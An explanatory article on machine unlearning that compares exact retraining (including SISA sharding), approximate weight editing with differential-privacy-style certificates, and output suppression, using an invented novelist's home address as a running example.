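# Three definitions of machine unlearning: exact retraining, approximate weight editing and output suppression

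## What machine unlearning is and the three approaches that carry the name

Machine unlearning refers to methods that aim to make a trained AI model forget something, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book. Researchers dispute what the term covers. Some methods train the model again without the unwanted data. Others change the trained model directly to approximate the result of retraining. A third group leaves the model unchanged and keeps the unwanted content from reaching the user. Papers describe all three as "unlearning", even though filtering a model's answers removes nothing from the model.

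### From training data to weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its outputs depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers inside the model, billions of them in a large one. Training sets these numbers. A program runs text from the training data through the model and, for a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, computes a loss:

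$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so the loss is small when the predictions were good. The program computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a tiny step that way, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

Suppose a company trains a language model on a huge collection of text that includes forty documents about Hanne Brock, a novelist invented for this example. Most are reviews and interviews, but one, an old parish newsletter, gives her home address. Training on the newsletter makes the tokens of that address a little more probable after her name. The update slightly changes a great many weights, which the model also uses for grammar and other street names, so no single weight holds the address. Every later document changes those weights again.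 After training, the model may complete "Hanne Brock lives at" with the right street and number, which researchers call memorization.

Now Brock asks the company to make the model forget her. The company can easily delete the forty documents from the dataset, but the model's weights are already fixed, and the model does not consult the dataset when it answers. Gray and Smith (2025) note in *Technologist Roundtable* that deleting data from a training set has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. The company also cannot delete the address from the model as it could delete a row from a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate a single training example in the weights, because the weights are not directly interpretable.

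### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set is the collection of training examples whose effect the company wants to remove, here the forty documents about Brock. The retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset and $F$ the forget set, the company's current model is $A(D)$ and the retrained reference is $A(D \setminus F)$.

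*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) defines unlearning as producing a model equivalent to the retrained one, or at least one that "behaves like" it. For a large language model, the retrained model is usually hypothetical, because somebody would have to pay for a second training run. The same retain set can also lead to many different models, since training normally involves random choices such as the starting values of the weights, so the retrained model is less definite than the notation suggests.

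The forget set also differs from what Brock asked for. She asked the company to make the model forget *her*, and somebody has to turn that into a list of documents. Gray and Smith's summary illustrates the difficulty with a home address, which people write in many different ways, so whoever compiles the list has to find each instance. A forty-first document that gives her street but misspells her name would stay in the retain set, and the retrained reference would learn from it.

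### How the term spread

The term "unlearning" is older than the language models that made it popular. In 2000 Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, described a way to train a support vector machine (a classifier whose boundary between two categories depends on a limited number of the training points) one point at a time. They could also reverse the procedure to remove a point and get exactly the solution that training without it would have given. They called this decremental "unlearning". They wanted to speed up a standard test of a classifier, not to protect privacy. The test leaves out each training point in turn and checks whether the classifier still gets that point right, which conventionally takes one training session per point.

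Cao and Yang introduced the phrase "machine unlearning" in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, where it means reversing the effects of a piece of training data on a learning system. Their three motives were privacy, security and usability. On security, they noted that an attacker can weaken a malware detector by slipping bad examples into its training data, and the detector stays weak until someone removes them. To illustrate usability, they described a colleague in their lab who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*, and the colleague's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search record, because the system still had what it had inferred from the search.

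Cao and Yang's method suits algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. One type of malware detector, for example, needs little more than counts of how many malicious programs contain each feature. To forget a program, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes, and the result is identical to a retrained model. For a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. Cao and Yang judged success by the share of test inputs on which the altered system and a retrained one give the same prediction, which they called completeness. It was 100% on three of their four systems and 99.4% on the other, a spam filter. Their paper also shows why neural networks are harder to handle this way. In an algorithm that learns step by step, removing one example may change one step,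 which may change every later step.

Cao and Yang mentioned the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. An operator can delete a link from a search index. The right to erasure in the EU's data protection regulation later became the main reason for research on machine unlearning, although Bogen and colleagues note that how this right applies to trained models remains open to debate.

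Much of the work that followed dealt with image classifiers, and often aimed to make the model forget a whole class such as "cats". In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to try unlearning specific sequences of tokens in a language model. They cite a real counterpart to Brock's case. In 2021 the chatbot Iruda drew the first lawsuit against an AI system under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, after it gave out people's exact home addresses and bank account numbers. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) points out that unlearning is harder in language models because they have many more possible outputs. An image classifier picks one of perhaps a few dozen classes, while a language model chooses among some 50,000 tokens at every position. Jang and colleagues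 also used a different test of success, one that requires no retrained model for comparison. They counted a sequence as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced, on average, text from outside its training data.

A year later, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove a whole fictional world from Meta's Llama2-7b. They aimed to reproduce the effect of retraining the model without the Harry Potter books, and reported that this took about one GPU-hour of further training, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for the original training. The altered model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Others doubted that the books were gone. A reply that appeared within months was titled *The Boy Who Survived: Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported* (2024).

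Harry Potter is all over the internet, so no one can be certain where a model learned a given fact about him. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing 200 writers, each with twenty questions and answers. They trained models on the whole set and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the writers. Because the writers exist nowhere else, the researchers knew exactly where the information came from, and they could also train a comparison model without the forget set. None of the existing methods they tested was effective.

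By then the targets had also become vaguer. Liu describes requests to unlearn a "concept", a "fact" or a piece of "knowledge", for which nobody can list all the examples. One such fact, that Joe Biden was president, appears in news articles, books and casual messages. WMDP is a benchmark that tests for dangerous knowledge with more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. A method does well on it if the altered model can no longer answer the questions. When nobody can list the forget set, it is unclear which model would count as the retrained reference.

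Bogen and colleagues connect this drift to a change in the meaning of "unlearning". A classifier has a fixed list of possible outputs, so research on classifiers could concentrate on removing the influence of training data from the weights. A generative model can produce text or images that resemble no particular item in its training data, and people began to care about those outputs too. The loose definition of unlearning therefore widened from removing the effects of targeted training data to also include suppressing targeted content in a model's outputs. They call these "fundamentally different goals".

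### The three approaches, applied to Hanne Brock

**Exact unlearning.** The company removes the forty documents from the dataset and retrains either the whole model or only the parts the documents could have affected. This guarantees that the forget set played no part in the resulting weights.

In **approximate unlearning**, the company alters the weights it already has so that the model comes close to one retrained without Brock's address. For instance, it might train the model further to make the address less probable. Some methods come with a mathematical bound on the remaining difference between the two models, but methods for large language models usually have no such proof, so the company has to test whether the address is gone.

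In **output suppression**, the company leaves the weights unchanged and stops the address from reaching the user, for example with a filter that replaces any answer about Brock with a stock reply. The weights still contain whatever the model learned from the newsletter, so the protection lasts only as long as the filter is in place and works.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) applies this kind of filter to the invented authors from TOFU. The filter determines whether the system gives the correct answer word for word or a hardcoded response.

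### The narrow and the broad definition

On July 17, 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation that works on data protection, held a roundtable of academic researchers and data protection regulators from around the world. Among other questions, the roundtable considered whether such a filter counts as machine unlearning. Gray and Smith, who wrote up the results, record two definitions. The narrow, "more stringent" definition covers exact and approximate unlearning but excludes methods that suppress a system's outputs without adjusting the underlying model. The broad, "more expansive" definition covers all three approaches.

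The distinction is not perfectly sharp even in their summary. They sometimes also use "suppression" for fine-tuning, additional training that teaches a model not to output something it has learned. Such training changes the weights, so only output suppression in the strict sense, which leaves the weights untouched, clearly falls outside the narrow definition.

The choice of definition mattered in practice in mid-2025. The experts agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on suppression filters instead. Under the narrow definition, most developers were therefore not doing machine unlearning.

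According to Gray and Smith, the researchers disagreed about the exact boundary but agreed that each method has a role and that people should carefully distinguish the methods by what each one does. The summary thanks only four academic researchers by name, several of whom had written about unlearning, so this is a small group's view rather than a survey of the field. Still, people can follow their advice without settling the definition. If the company has put a filter in front of its model, it can tell Brock so, and she will know that her address may still be in the weights.

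## Exact unlearning by retraining

A company needs exact unlearning if it wants to tell Hanne Brock that her forty documents played no part in its model. How much training it has to repeat depends on whether it prepared for deletion requests before it first trained the model.

### The definition

An unlearning procedure $U$ takes the dataset $D$, the forget set $F$ and the trained model $A(D)$, and returns a new model. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, call the procedure exact if, for every $D$, every $F$ and every set $T$ of possible models,

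$$\Pr[\,U(D, F, A(D)) \in T\,] = \Pr[\,A(D \setminus F) \in T\,]$$

For any set of models $T$, unlearning must be exactly as likely to produce a model in $T$ as training on the retain set would be.

We can't require $U$ to return the same weights as retraining, because two training runs on the same data don't return the same weights either, even from the same starting values. The program draws its batches of text in random order, and processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable sequence. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models with different training data may also end up with the same weights. So nobody can tell from a single model's weights whether the company left the newsletter out, and the evidence has to come from the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues offer a training algorithm that makes the two distributions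 identical, provided the company runs it correctly.

Suppose that training on the retain set produces model $a$ half the time and models $b$ and $c$ a quarter of the time each. A procedure that always returned $b$ would return a model that retraining could have produced, but it wouldn't be exact because it wouldn't match these probabilities. The choice among possible models can carry information about the deleted data. If an engineer retrained ten times without the newsletter and kept the copy that behaved most like the old model, the newsletter would still have influenced the result through the old model.

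The equality can apply to the weights or only to the outputs. If the weights have the same distribution, so do the outputs, but the reverse doesn't hold, because different weights can compute the same function. Nguyen and colleagues note that some researchers call equality of outputs "weak unlearning". Even weak unlearning requires equality on every possible input. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that agreement on a finite set of test prompts is not enough.

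Testing the equality directly would take a lot of computation, since every sample from the retrained distribution requires a full training run. Brock therefore has to trust the company, and Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the company is honest. Nguyen and colleagues describe a protocol by Eisenhofer and others that would replace some of this trust with cryptography. The company computes one proof that the model was trained on a particular dataset, and another that the deleted item is not in that dataset.

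### Full retraining and checkpoints

Full retraining meets the definition trivially, because $U$ discards the old model and runs $A$ on the retain set. This also discards everything the old model learned from text unrelated to Brock. For Llama2-7b, whose original training took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, retraining would occupy 1,000 GPUs for nearly eight days, and the next request would require retraining again.

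The company could instead collect requests and handle them together. Bourtoule and colleagues use this as their baseline, waiting for $K$ requests and then retraining once, so Nguyen and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they list an inability to handle batches as a disadvantage of retraining. The practical objections are stronger. Gray and Smith report that experts at the Future of Privacy Forum's roundtable doubted that adding deletions to a developer's regular retraining schedule would work. Removing a lot of material at once may damage abilities that nobody wanted to remove. One expert also expected developers to train from scratch less often as their model families mature and to update an existing base model instead, which would leave the base model's original training data in place.

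Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, can reduce the amount of retraining. If the company saved one just before training reached the newsletter, it can load that copy, remove the newsletter from the remaining text and continue training. The newsletter cannot have influenced the saved weights, so the guarantee is the same as for full retraining.

How much this saves depends on when the model saw the unwanted data. Suppose the model goes through its training text once, in random order, and the company saves checkpoints often. On average, the newsletter will appear halfway through, so removing it alone means repeating about half of the training. To remove all forty documents, the company has to restart from before the earliest one. That document appears, on average, after 1/41 of the training, so the company would have to repeat about 98% of it. If the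 model goes through the text several times, checkpoints help even less, because every document appears in the first pass.

Experts at the roundtable suggested that developers first train a base model on safe information, then use fine-tuning to add the data that people are more likely to want removed. This only helps if developers correctly guess which data that will be, and few would have expected a request to remove a parish newsletter.

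### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method that limits how far the influence of any one example can spread. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into $S$ equal parts, called shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, in isolation, so that the models never exchange updates.
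3. Within each shard, split the data further into $R$ slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then train on the first and second together and save again, and continue until the model has seen the whole shard.
4. To classify a new input, run it through all $S$ models and aggregate their answers, for instance by majority vote.

To delete an example, the company finds the shard and slice that contain it, loads the weights saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there. The other models never saw the example, so they stay as they are. The method for combining the models' votes must not depend on the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weight the votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and a deletion might have forced them to retrain it too.

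SISA's guarantee is exact in the sense that the company gets a model from the same distribution that SISA would have produced on the retain set. That model may be worse than an ordinary model trained on the same data.

For a single deletion, sharding makes retraining about $S$ times faster, because retraining time is proportional to the number of examples. Slicing adds much less, making retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the last steps train on nearly the whole shard and the company always has to repeat them. If the deleted example is in the last slice, retraining that shard's model is $(R+1)/2$ times faster.

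The advantage of sharding shrinks quickly when deletions arrive in batches. With 20 shards, one deletion touches one shard. A given shard escapes a random deletion with probability 0.95, and it escapes 20 of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The average number of shards that 20 random deletions touch is therefore

$$20 \times (1 - 0.95^{20}) \approx 12.8$$

so the company has to retrain almost two thirds of the system. Brock's request alone, with its forty documents scattered at random, would touch about 17.4 of the 20 shards. At 60 deletions the average is 19.1, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the speed-up disappears once there are more than about three requests per shard.

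They tested SISA on classifiers, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset. Purchase contains shopping records, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mini-ImageNet is a smaller version with 100 classes. The expected numbers of shards in the table come from the formula above.

| Dataset | Deletions | Expected shards touched, of 20 | Reported speed-up | Reported loss of accuracy |
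|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 3.7 | 8.01× | 16.7 percentage points |
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The number of deletions explains the 1.36-fold speed-up better than task complexity does, although Bourtoule and colleagues present it as their result for complex tasks. They also class Mini-ImageNet as complex, and it had the largest speed-up, with only four deletions.

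The loss of accuracy depends on the task. A model trained on one twentieth of the data may have too few examples of each class, and a vote among twenty weak models only partly makes up for that. On ImageNet, an ordinary model had the right label among its top five predictions 92.87% of the time, so a loss of 19 points is severe. Averaging the models' scores instead of counting their votes recovered about four points. Using more shards would reduce the computation needed for each deletion, but with more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over five points even on the simple tasks.

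Bourtoule and colleagues got better results by starting each shard's model from one pretrained on ImageNet, then training it on a shard of another image dataset, CIFAR-100. With ten shards, the accuracy loss fell to about four points, or less than one point on the five-guess measure. But the guarantee covers only the CIFAR-100 images, so this method can't remove an ImageNet photograph. Earlier in the paper, they criticise a rival method for relying on pretrained models that no guarantee covers.

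They also argue that a limit of a few dozen deletions is less restrictive than it sounds because, judging by data on requests to Google, people ask for the removal of only about one item in a million. I am more worried about the limit than they are, because it depends on the number of shards and doesn't grow with the dataset. In a collection of a billion documents, one in a million is 1,000 deletions, which would almost certainly affect every one of 20 shards. Handling the requests one at a time wouldn't help, because each would take about a twentieth of the compute of a full training run, so 1,000 of them would take about as much as fifty full runs.

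A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can reduce retraining by grouping those people's data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people who receive unfair predictions may be especially likely to ask, and that isolating their data could make the predictions even less fair.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee also requires deletion requests to be non-adaptive, meaning that they do not depend on the models the company has already released. Someone who asks for deletion because a chatbot gave out her address is making an adaptive request. Suppose people could work out from the system's answers which documents were in shard 3, and they asked the company to delete exactly those. The company would be left with nineteen full shards and an empty one. Random sharding of the retain set would almost never produce that, so the two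 distributions would no longer match. To fix this, the paper proposes drawing the shards independently of one another, so that a document can land in several shards or in none, and it proves deletion guarantees for adaptive requests under this scheme.

### Why large language models rarely use it

SISA would be awkward for a large language model. If each of the 20 models were as large as the original, the company would have to run all 20 to generate each token, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the text. With 50 slices per shard, the company would also have to save 1,000 sets of weights.

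A company cannot apply SISA to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. Meta did not train it in separable parts, so no part can be retrained alone. They add that even the methods that reduce retraining are very expensive at this scale. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at the retrained model, but they concede in *Position* that exact unlearning is "rarely attainable for large-scale models".

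Exact unlearning looks more feasible for data added in fine-tuning, because that stage is far shorter than the original training and the developer can keep the base model as a checkpoint. If the fine-tuning data include a customer's emails, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without them. This would probably not help Brock, because a parish newsletter from the web would most likely have been in the base model's training data.

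### What the guarantee leaves out

Exact unlearning guarantees that particular documents did not affect the weights, but it does not determine what the model can say. Gray and Smith explain why by distinguishing observable information, which appears explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which a model can only deduce from what appears there. In their example, a dataset contains the sentences "Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday" and "John's house is in Washington, DC". Together they imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, though neither sentence states it.

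Suppose Lucy asks the company to remove the fact that she will be in Washington. No document states this, so searching for it will find nothing. The company could delete the sentence about her visit, the one about John's house, or both. If it deletes only the sentence about John's house, the model loses a fact Lucy never asked anyone to remove, and a third document may still place his house in Washington. With only two sentences involved, the company can at least see its options. Other latent information depends on much more complicated patterns, and Gray and Smith's examples include abstract concepts such as "truth" and "personhood".

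Latent information can also reveal private facts about people whose documents are gone. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose data has all been removed from a model. If a user supplies her age group and address, the model may combine these with what it learned from many similar people and infer something about her health. They add that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a particular number even after retraining without any of the documents that contained it.

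CommonCanvas is a model that generates images from text descriptions. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. In this respect it resembles a model retrained after all such pictures were deleted. Yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user types "Mickey Mouse". Its training data include people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World.

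Gray and Smith mention a case like this to show that latent information survives exact unlearning. I think it shows something slightly different, which is that removing unlicensed copyrighted images does not remove every image of Mickey Mouse. He is visible in the photographs, so the model did not have to deduce what he looks like. A developer could add the photographs to the forget set and retrain. That would remove many legitimate holiday pictures, and the model might still be able to generate Mickey Mouse if the remaining data contained enough similar cartoon mice.

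Because of such cases, Bogen and colleagues call methods such as SISA "structural removal" rather than "exact unlearning". They worry that people will take "exact" to mean that these methods can perfectly unlearn anything, when they only apply to items that someone can point to in the training data. Gray and Smith record that the roundtable's experts also found "exact" misleading. "Structural removal" is the more careful name, but Yoon, Jun and No still used "exact" in 2026.

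### Finding the documents

Even observable information can be hard to remove, because the company has to find it first. The definition takes the forget set as given, so a document that the company's search misses, like the one that misspells Brock's name, stays in the training data even if the procedure is exact. Xu and colleagues likewise point out that, for language models in general, a forget set that is convenient to assemble can omit records that contributed to what the model learned.

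A company that runs an online service can usually find everything attached to a user's account. Training data for language models generally isn't linked to accounts or sorted by the people it mentions, so the company would have to train a classifier to search the text. Gray and Smith give the first Harry Potter book as a manageable case, since a classifier can search the dataset for every passage from it above some length. Building classifiers for every book, or for every person who asks, would be far more expensive.

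Sometimes the company also has to decide which data a request covers. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person who asks for her pictures to be removed from an image model's training data. The company could remove only the photographs that show her alone, or also family photographs, which show people who have made no request, or every photograph in which she appears, even in the background. All three rules satisfy the definition of exact unlearning. Face-recognition software will miss some photographs under any of them.

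## Approximate unlearning with a proven bound

Instead of retraining, the company can alter the weights it already has and try to prove that the result is close to the retrained reference. The proof needs a definition of "close". Yoon and colleagues give a general one, which must hold for every dataset $D$ and every forget set $F$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(U(D, F, A(D)),\; A(D \setminus F)\big) \le \tau$$

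Dist measures the distance between two probability distributions over models, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. If $\tau$ is zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning. If $\tau$ is large enough, even an unchanged model meets the definition, so a company's claim of approximate unlearning means little until the company specifies Dist and $\tau$.

### The (ε, δ) definition

One widely used version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. It requires that, for every set $T$ of possible models,

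$$\Pr[\,U(D, F, A(D)) \in T\,] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\,A(D \setminus F) \in T\,] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, whatever property of a model somebody looks for, unlearning produces a model with that property at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as retraining does, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Suppose one retrained model in 100 would complete "Hanne Brock lives at" with the right street by luck. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, at most about 2.7 unlearned models in 100 may do so.

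Suppose the company gives an expert a model that is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained. If $\delta$ is zero, the expert's confidence that the model was unlearned cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, even after inspecting every weight.

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest confidence the expert can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
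| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Researchers compare the unlearned model with different baselines. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare it with a retrained model. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, mostly compare it with a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure. The second comparison is easier to satisfy. A procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies it perfectly, because both models end up identical and useless. A certificate based on this comparison therefore has to come with a measurement of how well the model still works.

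### Close weights and close outputs

*Machine Unlearning: A Survey* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) divides approximate unlearning into strong and weak forms. Unlearning is strong if the distribution of the model's weights is close to that of a retrained model, and weak if only the distribution of its final outputs is. After weak unlearning, Brock's address might remain in the weights even though no prompt brings it out, and someone with a copy of the weights could still find it. Weak unlearning may be enough for a company that never releases its weights.

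Strong unlearning also requires more than bringing the weights close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each weight depends on a single training example and stays at zero if that example is missing. Suppose unlearning shrinks one of these weights from 5 to 0.001. The model is now almost identical to one retrained without the example, but anyone who sees 0.001 instead of zero can tell that the example was in the training data.

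Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues explain in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) that nobody can check the definition directly on a large network, so researchers usually test what it implies for the model's outputs.

### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues' method, certified removal, first moves the weights most of the way to the retrained model and then relies on noise to hide the remaining error. The first step can be illustrated with a model whose single weight $\theta$ estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 9. The loss on each data point $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training minimises the total loss, which gives $\theta = 4$.

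To delete the 9, the company looks at the loss on the two remaining points. At $\theta = 4$ its slope is $(4 - 1) + (4 - 2) = 5$, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 2. A Newton step divides the slope by the curvature and moves that far downhill, to $4 - 5/2 = 1.5$. The company can also get the slope from the deleted point alone. The three slopes sum to zero at the minimum, so the remaining two must cancel the slope of the 9, which is $4 - 9 = -5$. This gives the same answer:

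$$4 + \frac{4 - 9}{2} = 1.5$$

The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so this is exactly the retrained model. In a model with many weights, the slope becomes a list of numbers called the gradient, and the curvature becomes the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight.

The step is exact here because squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. If the loss is $(\theta - x)^4$ instead, training on all three points gives about 4.8, and retraining on 1 and 2 still gives 1.5. The curvature is now much greater at 4.8 than near 1.5, so a Newton step from 4.8 is too short and ends at about 3.6. Deleting a third of the data is an extreme case, of course. For linear models with a penalty on large weights, Guo and colleagues prove that the gradient left over after one deletion is no longer than

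$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ limits the gradient of any one example, $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and for squared loss $\gamma$ is zero, so there is no error at all.

Even a small leftover gradient can reveal the deleted example, because its direction depends on that example. Guo and colleagues hide it with noise, which they add during the original training rather than after the step. They draw a random vector $b$ and add the term $b^\top w$ to the loss, where $w$ is the vector of weights. If the Newton step leaves a gradient $u$, the resulting weights are exactly those that retraining would have produced with $b - u$ in place of $b$. When $b$ varies much more than the length of $u$, the two vectors are almost equally likely, so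 an observer can't reliably tell which one the company drew.

The errors add up over successive deletions, and once the sum of their bounds exceeds a limit set by the amount of noise, the company has to retrain. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million photographs of scenes, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions, about 1% of the data, lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

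The guarantee covers only the linear classifier, not the large pretrained network that extracted features from the photographs. SISA has the same limitation when applied to pretrained models. Guo and colleagues used the same setup for film reviews, with features from the language model RoBERTa.

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that a single Newton step is not enough in models with many weights, even for one deletion. Hiding the error that remains after the step takes so much noise that it damages parts of the model that should stay intact. A second step reduces the noise needed for one deletion from the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the order of $1/n$.

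### The link with differential privacy

A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability that the trained model falls in any given set by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus an additive $\delta$. A model trained this way already satisfies the unlearning definition for one deletion. The company can leave the weights unchanged because the deleted example had little influence on them.

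The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of deleted examples grows. Koloskova and colleagues give the standard formula: an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for one example becomes $(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon} \delta)$ for $k$ examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 20 deletions, the new $\varepsilon$ is 10, which allows the expert to be 99.995% confident. If $\delta$ was 0.00001, it grows to about 4.4. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound then rules out nothing. Brock's request covers forty documents, so $\varepsilon$ would be 20.

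Private training also protects every example equally, including the vast majority that nobody will ever ask to delete, and this lowers accuracy. Methods designed for unlearning can concentrate on the examples in the request. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, compare the two by their deletion capacity, the number of examples a company can delete before the model's expected loss on new data rises too far. For a model with $d$ weights trained on $n$ examples, the known guarantees are roughly $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions for private training and $n/d^{1/4}$ for Newton-type methods, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 weights, the guarantee for Newton-type methods is ten times larger.

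Differential privacy is also unnecessary for unlearning in some models. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by finding the most similar training example, so it stores its training data and is not private at all. But the company can delete an example perfectly by erasing its entry.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof for the Newton step requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped. A penalty on large weights ensures that the bowl has a single lowest point, so retraining can end in only one place, and a step from the old minimum lands close to it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training without the newsletter may end in a different one.

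The constants $C$ and $\gamma$ are also a problem, because the company needs their values to decide how much noise to add. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, they are 1 and 1/4 if the inputs are suitably scaled. Earlier proofs for neural networks replaced convexity with other conditions, but Koloskova and colleagues object that all of these require a smooth loss, and most also require a known limit on how fast the gradient changes. That limit is rarely easy to compute for modern networks, and one method requires noise that grows exponentially with it.

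Several proofs also assume a particular kind of training. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), for instance, starts from a model that minimises the training loss exactly. Developers of large language models usually stop training when the compute budget runs out, not at a minimum. The Hessian is also a practical obstacle because it would have about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights, although some newer methods avoid writing it out in full.

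Even for simple models, the certificate can fail to cover part of training. Developers often choose settings such as $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on their data. If the deleted examples influenced that choice, a model retrained with the same $\lambda$ still depends on them. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that every approximate method known in 2022 fails to unlearn when developers choose the model this way.

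### Certified methods for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by building the necessary limits into the unlearning procedure. Their main method is a form of noisy fine-tuning:

1. Scale the weights down, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most $C_0$. This limits how far apart the original model and a retrained one can be.
2. Train on the retain set for a small number of steps. At each step, cap the length of the gradient and add random noise to every weight.
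3. Once the noise is sufficient for the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way.

The noise gradually blurs the difference between the two possible starting points, while the caps keep that difference from growing too fast. The last stage can't weaken the guarantee because it never uses the forget set.

They tested this on very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was a random tenth of the data, and the target was $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. On CIFAR-10, the noisy steps destroyed almost all of the network's accuracy, which then recovered during fine-tuning. Reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 passes when retraining from scratch, and reaching 50% took 23 passes compared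 with 30. With larger networks, unlearning took almost as many passes as retraining. They placed a small trainable network on top of a frozen, publicly trained one and reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never got above 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this loss of accuracy to the number of weights. If each of $d$ weights receives noise of typical size $\sigma$, the total noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while the cap keeps the useful gradient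 at a fixed length. The total noise is about $2{,}100\,\sigma$ for their MNIST network, which has 4.36 million weights, and would be about forty times as much, $84{,}000\,\sigma$, for a model with seven billion.

To remedy this, they divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the model less at each step. When they deleted one whole class from CIFAR-10, this version reached 83.37% accuracy, compared with 86.14% for retraining, and took less than a minute instead of 46 minutes.

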